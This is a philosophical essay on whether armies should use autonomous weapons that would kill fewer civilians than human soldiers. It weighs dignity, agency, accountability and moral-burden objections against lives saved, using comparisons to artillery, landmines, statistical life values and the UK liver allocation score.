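One thought experiment describes a racist who longs to kill members of some ethnic group. His country then fights a just war against an enemy from that group. He enlists, obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, even though he does only what a decent soldier would do. They would feel the same unease about a sociopath who follows the rules but is unmoved by the deaths he causes.

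An autonomous weapon has no hatred, so it is more like the sociopath. Purves and colleagues favour an account on which acting for a reason means taking some fact to count in support of the act. A soldier can treat a gunner's shelling of a village as a reason to shoot him. They think a machine only responds to inputs, even if it picks exactly the same targets as a conscientious soldier.

This part of Purves and colleagues' case depends on a disputed view of the mind, and they acknowledge that some people expect machines to have minds like ours one day. Even if they are right about the machine, the officer who launches it can still have good reasons, such as stopping the shelling. He has no reason to kill this particular gunner instead of the one beside him, but neither does a mortar crew. Purves and colleagues would answer that the machine chooses more than a mortar shell does, so the officer's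 reasons don't cover all of its choices.

That answer has an odd result for landmines. An ordinary mine kills anyone who steps on it. A mine with good sensors might spare civilians, but it would choose its victims without having reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that the smart mine therefore faces a serious objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary one, but they add that its better discrimination counts heavily in its favour. Most people would go further and say that if an army must use mines, it should use the ones that spare civilians.

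Their claim is *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts for something but other considerations can outweigh it. They suggest that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 "might very well" outweigh it, but they don't say whether cutting them from 50 to 30 would. The smaller number of lives saved doesn't settle this, because the smaller conflict probably also involves far fewer killings without the right reasons.

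Suppose that, instead of a machine, an army could send a unit of rule-following sociopaths that would wrongly kill 30 civilians, where an ordinary unit would wrongly kill 50. A commander might hesitate to send the sociopaths, mainly for fear that they would stop following the rules. If he were certain they wouldn't, sending the ordinary unit would mean letting 20 more civilians die so that the killing was done from better motives. He has good reason to dislike sending the sociopaths, but the 20 lives seem to matter more.

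### Whether critics idealise soldiers

Heller argues that critics compare the machine with a soldier who sees clearly, thinks rationally and keeps his emotions under control. Few such soldiers exist in combat, and he cites experiments to show how far real people fall short:

- About a quarter of 2,000 US soldiers hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets in a simulation of combat.
- High anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40%.
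- Anxious police officers made the wrong decision almost 20% of the time when suspects were either armed or surrendering, about twice as often as calm ones.
- Of Norwegian cadets who had gone almost without sleep, 59% were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.

The last result also means that about four in ten exhausted cadets were unwilling, which gives Leveringhaus some support. Heller could accept this and still point out that compassion does not protect a civilian whom a soldier mistakes for a fighter. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of the civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

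Emotions can cause mistakes as well as prevent cruelty. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett on an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who mistook a camera for a gun and fired on a group that included Reuters photojournalists. According to Barrett, fear and tension in the heat of the moment can make a neutral object look threatening. In research that Heller cites, angry soldiers noticed less of their surroundings and ignored new information, and people angry about one thing tended to blame others who had nothing to do with it, which is roughly how revenge killings of civilians begin.

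Heller is less consistent about what kind of war he has in mind. He plays down compassion because most modern killing happens at a distance, but much of his evidence about fear, noise and exhaustion comes from soldiers in danger or from experiments that imitate their situation. A drone pilot has less reason to panic, as well as less chance to feel pity. Heller's evidence on biased thinking applies better to remote warfare. For example, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan partly because its arch fitted the description of a nearby Taliban base, although arches are common there.

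Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, argue that critics don't need to idealise anyone. They hold that people wrote the law of war for flawed people, and they agree with Docherty that whoever kills must understand what it means to take a life. Soldiers who fire into a wood to find out if the enemy is there don't know whom they might hit, but they know what hitting someone means. On this view, programming a machine in advance isn't the same as deciding to kill at the time.

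They also accuse Heller of idealising the machine. He relied on a company's figure of 94.78% accuracy in sorting photographs of consumer goods to show that it could recognise objects, and on a promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels to show that it could spot guns. The complaint is fair, and later progress in machine vision doesn't make a shopping mall test good evidence about a battlefield. But the complaint is about accuracy, and the 1,000-strike example assumes that the machine would kill fewer civilians.

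Heller's rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, asks how human agency is supposed to help the people caught up in a war. If it makes soldiers kill fewer civilians, critics of autonomous weapons should change their minds once a machine does better. If it doesn't, they have to explain why it is worth more than the lives the machine would save. Schwarz and Renic are right that agency can matter even in flawed people, since Leveringhaus's argument needs only soldiers who are able to refuse. But they don't show that it matters enough to let 20 civilians die, and they resist that comparison because they think machines and humans shouldn't be judged by the same standard of effectiveness. A government choosing between the two still has to decide whether to accept those 20 deaths.

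### Whether someone should feel the weight of a killing

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, accepts that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer if machines did the killing. But he thinks "someone should bear the moral burden of war", and asks what sort of people we would be if we handed it to machines. Rosert and Sauer likewise worry about armies outsourcing the moral burden of killing, so that no soldier has it on their conscience.

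Heller and Lim, like Zając, doubt that soldiers feel much of the burden of killing at the time. Someone who thinks the burden matters can reply that it usually comes later, once the soldier is safe and has time to think. That is true of many soldiers, and Heller admits that it is a relevant difference between them and machines.

Guilt is the right response to killing, but it doesn't follow that we should arrange for somebody to feel it. Grief is the right response to a friend's death, and a person who felt none would be missing something, but nobody would let a friend die so that someone could grieve. If human soldiers carry out the 1,000 strikes, they will have 50 mistaken deaths on their consciences. It would be strange to count their guilt over the 20 deaths the machine would have avoided as a benefit that helps to justify those deaths.

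A better argument for the burden is that people who feel the weight of killing do less of it. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that modern people could become like "screws in a machine", contributing to acts whose effects they can't imagine and wouldn't approve of if they could. A staff officer who never hears how a strike felt to the person who carried it out may order the next one more readily.

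This could easily cancel the machine's advantage. At 30 wrongful deaths per 1,000 strikes, an army that carried out 1,667 strikes instead of 1,000 would be back at 50 wrongful deaths. Such an increase is plausible where computers supply the targets. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that one American system let people sign off as many as 80 targets an hour, enough to approve all 1,000 strikes in under 13 hours. A person still approved each target in that system, so keeping a human in the process doesn't guarantee restraint. Limiting the number of strikes directly seems a more reliable safeguard than relying on soldiers to feel bad enough to object.

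People might still feel the burden of killing when a machine does it. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, the US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander (2025) argues that people who deploy an autonomous weapon may feel responsible for what it does. A commander can't control each Marine in the field, but still feels responsible if one of them murders a civilian. Alexander thinks an operator could come to feel the same about a machine, especially after working closely with it. Philosophers have long discussed a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. He will feel something that a bystander doesn't, and we would think less of him if he didn't. An officer whose machine killed a child might feel this too.

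If Alexander is right, a society that uses the machine can still feel the burden of killing, so that burden is a much weaker reason to refuse the machine. Its operators would probably feel less than someone who had fired at close range, but they would also have fewer mistaken deaths to feel responsible for.

### What soldiers pay for carrying it

Clinicians use the term *moral injury* for the lasting damage people suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Alexander lists guilt, shame, distrust of others, loss of faith, substance abuse and suicide among its signs. Moral injury overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but PTSD has more to do with fear, as when a veteran jumps at a loud noise years after the danger has passed.

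Heller cites numerous studies in which drone operators had much lower rates of PTSD than soldiers in close combat. We would expect lower rates in people who were never in physical danger, so they are weak evidence about how much guilt operators carry. A drone operator may watch a man with his family for days before killing him and then see the bodies. Another study Heller cites found more psychiatric symptoms in drone operators than in pilots of ordinary aircraft. Danger can't explain that result, but long shifts might explain it as well as guilt does.

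Some drone operators seem to feel very little. Heller quotes one who compared the work to a video game. So if an army keeps human operators so that someone bears the burden of killing, that burden will fall mainly on the most conscientious of them.

Is it fair to ask people to bear the burden of killing? We do ask people to accept emotional distress for the sake of others. Telling a patient in person that she is dying is harder for a doctor than sending a letter, and it is better for the patient. But an enemy fighter who dies in a strike does not obviously benefit from the months of insomnia that the person who killed him suffers afterward.

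Firing squads also suggest that people don't think killers ought to suffer. Some squads load one rifle with a blank so that each member can hope he didn't fire a fatal shot. Most people see this as a kindness, but it would be a kind of cheating if it were important for an executioner to feel the full weight of an execution.

Conscripts don't choose the burden of killing, and many volunteers sign up at eighteen with little idea of what killing will do to them. This weakens the argument that soldiers may be asked to bear the burden because they volunteered. Strawser has described how a society can exploit soldiers by leaving them with moral choices they aren't equipped to make, but he and his co-authors deny that this makes it better to send machines that feel nothing. They conclude that armies should recruit only people who are reasonably capable of making such choices.

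Screening recruits would be sensible even without autonomous weapons, but it wouldn't spare the people who pass. If the burden of killing has value because killing in a country's name is a serious matter, the country's leaders and voters have at least as much reason to feel it as a twenty-year-old drone operator. They could attend inquests, publish the names of the dead and meet the families, none of which requires a human to select each target.

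The harm to soldiers is a further reason to use the machine when it also kills fewer civilians, as Riesen's argument about operators implies.

### Who answers for the deaths

Human Rights Watch argues that if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, a court might have no one to convict. This worry and the worry about human agency can each arise without the other, though people often confuse them. A zoo may have to pay for the injuries an escaped tiger causes, even though no human decided to injure anyone. A soldier who kills someone because of an honest and reasonable mistake has decided to kill, but usually hasn't committed a crime.

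That second case covers many of the 50 people whom human soldiers would wrongly kill. Their families might get an apology or some money, but they would seldom see anyone convicted. Heller therefore says that an accountability gap counts against the machine only if it is larger than the gap with human soldiers.

The gap in responsibility could be larger with a machine. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but a machine can't commit a crime. Leveringhaus points out, however, that the people who send the machine know it may behave in ways they can't foresee and choose to expose others to that risk. If the risk was unreasonable, they were reckless. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also holds that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons.

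Before using the weapons, governments could pass laws that make a named officer answer for each launch, require the machine to record what it detected, and promise compensation for every civilian it wrongly killed. They could pay this compensation without first finding a commander guilty. After Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan in 2012 and murdered villagers, the United States paid the families, although he had acted outside the chain of command.

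The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to interpret human expressions of blame and react appropriately. That might help the robot make fewer mistakes, but it would do little for a bereaved family, who could reasonably want to hear from the officer who sent the robot.

Simpson and Müller deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question about these weapons, and they seem to be right about the choice between 50 deaths and 30. A state that can't say who will answer for the 30 deaths the machine causes should settle that before launching it. Once it has, the fact that no human pulls the trigger is no longer a reason to think that no one will answer for them.

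## Policies that already decide life and death by numbers

Armies and governments already kill people, or let them die, without anyone thinking about those people individually. Gunners shell a wood without knowing who is in it, and a transport department turns down a crash barrier because it would prevent too few deaths for the money. Defenders of autonomous weapons can use such practices in a consistency argument:

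1. We accept several practices that settle who lives and who dies by treating people as numbers.
2. Letting a machine select targets does not differ from all of these practices in any way that matters morally.
3. So we can't reject the machine on the ground that it treats people as numbers.

This argument answers the complaint of Heyns and others that a machine treats the person it kills as a data point. It does not answer objections made on other grounds, such as Leveringhaus's claim that a soldier's freedom to hold fire has value. It also can't prove that the machine is acceptable, because we might be wrong to accept the older practices, as many societies were once wrong to accept slavery.

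### Artillery, mines and missiles

Kahn observed that missiles can't value life any more than autonomous weapons can. In Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, the philosopher Patrick Lin adds that we don't demand respect from dogs in war either, although a dog's mind is more like ours than a machine's is. He thinks it makes little sense to expect moral concern from things that are incapable of it. He suggests that if killing does require moral reflection, perhaps it should come from the weapon's designers and the politicians who authorise its use.

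A person chooses where a missile or shell will land, but often has no idea who is there. By common estimates, artillery caused most of the casualties in the first two years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Much of the fire landed on trenches and tree lines whose occupants the gunners never saw.

Mines are more like autonomous weapons, because the victim sets them off after the soldier who laid them has gone. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly count by campaigners, recorded more than 5,700 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2023, most of them civilians. About 160 countries belong to the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so mines are not simply accepted. But those countries banned them mainly because they go off under children as well as soldiers and can stay in the ground for decades. The treaty still allows mines designed for vehicles, which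 also kill without anyone choosing the victim. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

### Limits on expected civilian deaths

Before a planned air strike, officers may estimate how many civilians it will kill, using the size of the bomb, the type of building and the time of day. Some armed forces have compared this estimate with a fixed number. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them. In December 2024 the newspaper reported that after the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel had let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its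 rules but said it followed the law.

In the American case, people still judged whether to strike, and the number determined who had to approve it. But they had to consider the civilians only as an estimated number, and nobody needed to know who the 30 were. The rule of proportionality requires something similar, because planners must estimate how many people will die to compare civilian harm with military advantage.

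A critic of autonomous weapons could say that a decent commander treats such a number as a terrible loss, while a machine merely processes it. That may be true, but a critic who says this concedes that people can count lives without disrespecting them. The wrong would then depend on who does the counting, so the critic could no longer object simply that the machine treats people as numbers.

### The price of a statistical life

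A statistical life is a death averted among people whom nobody can name in advance. Regulators put a money value on it to compare the benefits of safety measures with their costs. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

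The value comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

Suppose a crash barrier would cost $100 million. If it would prevent eight deaths, the benefit is 8 × $14.2 million, or $113.6 million, and the barrier is worth building. If it would prevent six, the benefit is only $85.2 million. Unless the barrier also prevents enough injuries or other damage to make up the difference, the department should spend the money elsewhere, and six people will probably die on that road.

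The $14.2 million figure sets how much to spend on preventing deaths. Paying that amount does not entitle anyone to kill a person. A department that refused to use any figure would still have to decide when to stop building barriers.

Valuing every life at the same figure can be a way of treating people as equals. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began to value the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure. The economist W. Kip Viscusi had told it that there was "no sound rationale" for this approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission went back to a single value for all ages in February 2026. People can disagree about whether a child's death is worse than an adult's, but a regulator that sets different values for different groups has to rank them.

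### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

Britain ranks people when it allocates livers. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, says an allocation scheme could aim to give each liver to the sickest patient, to the patient who would live longest with it, or to the patient whose life it would extend most. In 2018 the National Health Service (NHS) chose the third aim.

When a liver becomes available from a donor whose brain has died, a computer estimates how long each eligible adult on the national waiting list would live with that liver and without it. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score. Children and some urgent cases have priority, but otherwise the liver is offered first to the adult with the highest score, whose doctors can accept or decline it. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four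 times longer for liver transplants*.

The estimates cover only the next five years, or about 1,826 days. The figures below are typical of older and younger patients with equally diseased livers.

| Predicted days of life in the next five years | Patient aged 60 or over | Patient aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---:|---:|
| With a transplant | 1,600 | 1,570 |
| Without a transplant | 260 | 860 |
| Gain from the transplant | 1,340 | 710 |

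The UK's score for matching livers to patients ignores survival beyond five years after a transplant, so an older patient can get a liver that might have given a younger one another 40 years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the problem to this limit, which the designers seem to have chosen because they lacked longer records. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would put younger people at a disadvantage.

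Under the old regional system, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than patients over 60. BBC News found that by 2023, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer. One of them, Sarah Meredith, had been on the list for two years. Narayanan and colleagues report that she found no way to appeal her score and that her doctors couldn't override it.

The NHS defends the scheme by saying it prevents deaths on the waiting list. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found it saved more lives than the old system, though they suspect that sharing livers nationally accounts for some of the gain. More recent figures are less impressive. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10 to 11% before the scheme and has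 varied between 6 and 12% since.

An official review has now recommended changes, including a score based on need, a right of appeal and a different treatment of age, according to *NLOS*, a response by PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins before 40. Manas (2025) wrote in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow.

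Patients' strong objections were mostly to this score rather than to scoring itself. PSC Support wants a score that measures the right things, and a tool that lets patients calculate their own. A better score would answer these accuracy-dependent objections. The demand for an appeal is closer to a dignity objection, because an appeal would have a person look at the individual case. But an appeal also corrects mistakes, which seems to be much of its attraction.

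### Killing and failing to save

The government uses the liver score to decide whom to help and the price of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Disease and car crashes cause the deaths it doesn't prevent, so these policies fail to save people rather than kill them. Most people think killing is much harder to justify. A hospital may offer a liver to someone else before a patient with a low score, but it may not kill that patient for his organs.

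So someone can consistently accept the liver score and refuse the machine, but they need to explain why killing a person requires individual attention when leaving a person to die does not. The explanation might be that an army owes more to people it attacks than a hospital owes to people it can't treat. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify accepting artillery and mines while refusing the machine, because they kill people too.

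### Named and statistical people

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that strangers will send money if a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but that hardly anyone will weep if a tax cut lets hospitals decline and causes a few more deaths that nobody can trace. A defender of the dignity objection could say that a machine attacks a particular person, whereas a decision about a crash barrier affects nobody in particular.

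This difference separates the machine from the barrier but not from the liver score, which passes over named patients on a list. The difference also depends on timing. An officer who launches the machine knows only what kind of person it will attack and roughly where, so the victims are as anonymous to him as the people who will die on the roads next year. Who they are is settled when the sensors find them, just as a mine's victim is settled when someone steps on it.

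The difference may also distort our view of the 1,000 strikes. The 20 civilians whom the machine would save are statistical lives, and nobody will ever know which 20 they were. That makes them easy to overlook when we imagine one man facing a robot, but the people who die if the army refuses the machine will be particular people too.

### Rules that people write

Doctors and officials chose the aim of the liver scheme, discussed it with patient groups and published it. The computer only applies their rule. A critic might say that an autonomous weapon, by contrast, makes a judgement about an individual that nobody has made beforehand.

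But people also choose a weapon's target profile, and the liver score shows how little people may understand a rule they have adopted. The weight of each factor in the score came from statistical analysis of past patients. Narayanan and colleagues describe how the score predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. No doctor would have deliberately written a rule that assumed this. As a result of the prediction, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, and the NHS revised it in 2022.

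A better distinction is that patients can argue with the people who make the rules. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, the NHS announced that children would get higher priority for adult donor hearts. An enemy soldier can't lobby the army attacking him to change its target profile. This distinguishes the machine from the liver score, but not from the army's artillery officers, whom he can't lobby either.

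### Choices that scarcity forces

The NHS has too few donor livers. About 700 people were waiting for one in 2023, and 69 had died waiting the year before. Some patients will not get a liver whatever rule the NHS adopts, so a patient who loses out can't object merely because somebody had to choose. Nothing comparable forces an army to let a machine choose its targets.

The NHS has to choose between patients because donated livers are scarce, but it doesn't have to use a computer score to do so. Roughly half of donated livers come from people whose hearts have stopped, and doctors at the nearest transplant centre decide who gets most of these. PSC Support calls this a lifeline because it lets doctors help some of the patients the score disadvantages. The NHS could let doctors allocate the rest too, or hold a lottery. If it may use a score because the score saves more lives, an army can give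 the same reason for using the machine.

The army could also call off the strikes, which would save the targets as well as the civilians. That option is a good reason to object to an unnecessary attack, whoever carries it out. But if the army is going to make the 1,000 strikes anyway, refusing the machine changes who selects the targets and doesn't spare them.

### Accepting the machine or condemning the older practices

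These differences let a defender of the dignity objection accept the liver score and the crash barriers. The older weapons are harder to reconcile with the objection, as Jenkins and Purves argued against Sparrow. One possible reply is that a gunner can't consider the men in a distant trench individually, so he withholds nothing from them. When a machine examines a man closely and kills him before any person has looked, the man is denied attention that someone could have given him. But the army could then remove the complaint by fitting the machine with worse sensors, which wouldn't benefit anyone.

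Critics can become consistent either by accepting that treating people as numbers is sometimes permissible and dropping this complaint against the machine, or by condemning the older practices too. Germany's constitutional court moved toward the second position in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. According to Defense One, one reason was that the law treated the passengers as objects to be sacrificed for a larger number of people on the ground. A human would have given the order under that law, so the court's idea of dignity requires more than a human decision-maker.

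Few governments would extend this reasoning to artillery, because they couldn't fight a modern war without it. Pacifists would welcome being unable to fight one, but most opponents of autonomous weapons are not pacifists.

Sharkey considers whether all killing in war offends dignity, whether only weapons that cause extreme suffering or humiliation do, or whether autonomous weapons do so in a way that nothing else does. She concludes that autonomous weapons offend dignity, but so do other weapons and some civilian machines, such as robots that take over the care of old people entirely. She gives this and the ambiguity of the word "dignity" as reasons not to rely on dignity alone. The argument she finds most convincing depends on how accurate the machines are. She thinks they can't reliably tell civilians from fighters, and sees no good reason to expect that they ever will.

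Someone who thinks that shelling a trench violates dignity has a reason not to add another weapon that does the same. But the machine may replace the shelling. If the army would otherwise carry out the 1,000 strikes by firing artillery at map coordinates, refusing the machine protects nobody from being killed as a number, and 20 more civilians die. The dignity complaint can count against the machine only where it would replace someone who looks at the target before firing, such as a sniper or a drone pilot.

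## How much a dignity claim weighs against lives

Suppose one of the dignity claims is sound, and a machine wrongs every person it selects as a target, even a soldier the army may lawfully kill. Whether the army should then refuse to use the machine for its 1,000 strikes depends on how serious that wrong is compared with 20 more civilian deaths.

### The break-even weight

Let *d* be the moral weight of wronging one target and *v* the weight of one life. Humans wrongly kill *h* civilians per strike and the machine kills *m*. Over *N* strikes, the machine wrongs *N* people and saves *N* × (*h* − *m*) lives, so the army should refuse it only if

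*N* × *d* > *N* × (*h* − *m*) × *v*

Dividing both sides by *N* × *v* gives

*d* / *v* > *h* − *m*

In the example, *h* is 0.05 and *m* is 0.03, so the gap is 0.02. To justify refusing the better machine, the dignity wrong must weigh more than one fiftieth of a life. This break-even weight depends on how much better the machine is, but not on the number of strikes. In each row below, humans would wrongly kill 50.

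| Civilians the machine wrongly kills | Lives it saves | Break-even weight |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 49 | 1 | 1/1,000 of a life |
| 45 | 5 | 1/200 |
| 30 | 20 | 1/50 |
| 10 | 40 | 1/25 |
| 0 | 50 | 1/20 |

Someone who thinks the wrong weighs a thirtieth of a life should refuse the machine that kills 30 and accept the one that kills 10. Their objection still applies to the second machine, but the lives saved outweigh it. Someone who thinks the wrong weighs more than a twentieth of a life should refuse even a flawless machine, because it can't save more people than humans would have killed. That limit would be higher if humans killed more people by mistake. If every mistaken strike killed a family of four instead of one person, all the break-even weights would quadruple.

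The formula holds only if using the machine wrongs each target separately, but an expressive wrong might occur just once, when the army insults its enemies by adopting the machine. To justify refusing the machine, that single insult would have to outweigh 20 lives over 1,000 strikes and 200 lives over 10,000.

### Judging whether the wrong is that serious

*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends break-even analysis to officials who have to consider dignity but can't measure it. It reprints an example from the US Department of Justice, which wanted more space in public toilets so that wheelchair users could manage without help. In toilets with outward-opening doors, the cost exceeded the measurable benefits by about $32.6 million a year, and the department expected 677 million uses a year. The rule was therefore worthwhile if users valued safety, independence and freedom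 from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit, and nobody needs a theory of dignity to see that avoiding humiliation is worth more than that. For inward-opening doors, the break-even value was about $2.20 a visit.

It is less obvious whether a dignity wrong weighs more than a fiftieth of a life. Sunstein suggests comparing something that has no assigned value with things that do. In official figures he reprints, a non-fatal heart attack in someone aged 55 to 64 is valued at $200,000 and a statistical life at $9.6 million, which makes the heart attack about one forty-eighth of a life. Such figures for illness mostly cover treatment and lost earnings, so this one probably understates how bad a heart attack is. Still, the comparison suggests that the army should refuse the machine only if being selected by it is, on top of being killed, roughly as bad as a heart attack.

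Suppose a targeted soldier could choose between a marksman who is certain to kill him and a machine that has a 98% chance of killing him. He should prefer the marksman only if being selected by a machine is worse than losing a 2% chance of survival. Probably few soldiers would choose the marksman.

A critic can reply that how serious a wrong is doesn't depend only on what its victim would give up to avoid it. Buying a starving man's vote for a loaf of bread is a serious wrong, even if he is willing to sell it. That is true, but buying votes also harms everyone else in the election. The critic would have to say who else the machine wrongs, or why the target's own view counts for so little.

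### Whether wrongs and lives can be added

The calculation puts dignity and lives on one scale. Sunstein considers the objection that human goods differ in kind, so no amount of money is equivalent to dignity. He agrees that goods differ, but argues that officials who must decide can't avoid giving dignity some value. An army that refuses the machine when it would save 20 lives and uses it when it would save 40 has in effect valued the wrong at between a fiftieth and a twenty-fifth of a life, even if nobody calculated it.

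Some philosophers deny that wrongs to different people add up, because nobody suffers the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* points out that deaths then don't add up either, since nobody dies 20 times. This view doesn't help the dignity objection. If we can compare only one person's complaint with another's, a civilian who dies because the army refused the machine has a stronger complaint than a fighter who would have died anyway and objects to how he was selected. The fighter's complaint would be stronger only if the indignity were worse than death.

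### Absolute prohibitions

An absolutist holds that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Rosert and Sauer take this view of autonomous weapons, calling it "unacceptable under any circumstances" to leave the decision to kill to algorithms. They cite the German constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable. On this view, an army must refuse the machine however many lives it would save, so the break-even weight is irrelevant.

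An army with an absolute duty never to risk killing an innocent person couldn't fight at all. So an absolutist who isn't a pacifist has to explain why an army need only limit its mistaken killings but may never let a machine select a target. The usual explanation is that the army intends the selection but not the mistakes. That makes the view consistent, but it still puts sparing one fighter an indignity ahead of preventing the deaths of any number of children.

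Absolute rules are also hard to apply to risks. Suppose a piloted drone starts choosing its own targets if the enemy jams its radio link, which happens on one flight in 10,000. An absolutist could forbid every flight and give up a drone that a human almost always controls. Or they could allow a small enough chance of the wrong, but they would then have to say how small, and why the number of lives at stake doesn't affect that limit.

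### Prohibitions that yield when enough is at stake

Threshold deontologists hold that a prohibition applies until obeying it would be disastrous. On this view, torturing an innocent person may be wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand. The threshold can be a fixed number, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong.

A fixed threshold would have the strange result that a general could make its use permissible by planning more attacks, even though the machine would treat each target exactly as before. If the threshold were 25 lives, the army couldn't use the machine for 1,000 strikes, which would save 20 people, but could use it for 1,250, which would save 25. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander similarly argues that someone one life short of a threshold might be allowed to pull another person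 into danger to have enough people to save.

It makes more sense to set the threshold as the number of lives the army must save for each target it wrongs. But that number is a break-even weight, and according to the encyclopedia, a threshold that rises with the wrong may be equivalent to a kind of consequentialism.

Alexander also thinks thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", in the words of *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018). It is hard to say, for example, why a threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. That complaint alone isn't very strong, because a voting age of eighteen is also somewhat arbitrary, and nobody concludes that young children should vote. The more serious complaint is that if a prohibition rests on the worth of the person it protects, it is unclear why the number of other people in danger should ever lift it. A threshold deontologist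 can answer that the others have the same worth. That is a good answer, but it implies that the 20 civilians have a claim based on their worth too.

The thresholds in these debates are usually for torturing or killing an innocent person. Most of the machine's targets are people the army is allowed to kill anyway, and the only wrong done to them is in how the machine selects them. The threshold for this wrong should be far lower than the one for torture, whatever that is.

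### Small wrongs to many people

Many people would let one person die to save a large number from being permanently bedridden, but not to spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle that explains both judgements, on which people's claims add up only if each is strong enough compared with the claim on the other side. Philosophers call views of this kind limited aggregation. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* gives paraplegia as an example of a harm close enough to death in severity to count against it.

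If being selected by a machine is more like a headache than like paraplegia, the army should use the machine to save even one civilian, however many fighters it wrongs. If it is more like paraplegia, the wrongs add up and easily exceed the break-even weight.

Limited aggregation makes the most difference between these extremes. Suppose a harm counts against a death only if it is at least a tenth as bad. A dignity wrong that weighs a twenty-fifth of a life exceeds the break-even weight of a fiftieth, so simple addition favours refusing the machine. Limited aggregation favours using it, because the wrong falls below the one-tenth threshold and does not count. On this view, only a much more serious dignity wrong could justify refusal. The one-tenth threshold is invented. *On Limited Aggregation* describes how hard it is to explain why adding is acceptable for some harms and not for others.

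It seems better to weigh a fighter's dignity against the number of deaths the machine would prevent than against each person's risk, even though nobody knows in advance who would die. A critic of the machine could argue that if 100,000 people live in the area, it reduces each person's risk of being killed by mistake by only 1 in 5,000, which may look too small to compete with the fighter's dignity. But by that reasoning a health service could set one broken leg instead of vaccinating a city and saving 20 lives.

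### Why the army can't say it only lets people die

A surgeon who won't kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others can say that he only lets the five die. A government that refused to execute murderers, in a country where executions deterred murder, could say that the murderers killed the additional victims. An army that refuses the machine has no such defense, because its own missiles kill the 20 additional civilians. It kills people under either option, and chooses only the process by which it selects them. A court that refuses a more accurate machine has no such defense either, because the court itself jails the innocent people.

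The rule against using people also does little to support the army's refusal of the machine. The surgeon needs the healthy patient's organs to save the others, but the machine doesn't need the fighters to save civilians. It saves civilians by telling them apart from fighters, and they would be just as safe if the fighters had stayed at home. The case is closer to that of a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers to one. Most people accept diverting the trolley even though the one worker would otherwise have lived, whereas most of the machine's targets would have died anyway.

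Many deontologists also hold that we may not commit a wrong now to prevent more wrongs later, even if the later wrongs would be our own. On this view, a man may not break a promise today so that he will break fewer next year. But when the army chooses who or what will select the target of a strike, that one choice determines both how the target is treated and how much danger civilians are in, so the army isn't doing one thing to prevent another.

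A better defence would be that the 50 deaths are nobody's fault, while letting a machine select targets is a deliberate wrong. Simpson and Müller hold that a mistaken killing can go against someone's rights without anyone being to blame, as when a well-built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. But they excuse a weapon's mistakes only if its makers have reduced the risk as far as technology allows. If armies owe civilians the same care when they send soldiers, this excuse doesn't cover deaths that an available machine would have prevented. The army would first have to show that the machine was not an acceptable option, which is the point in dispute.

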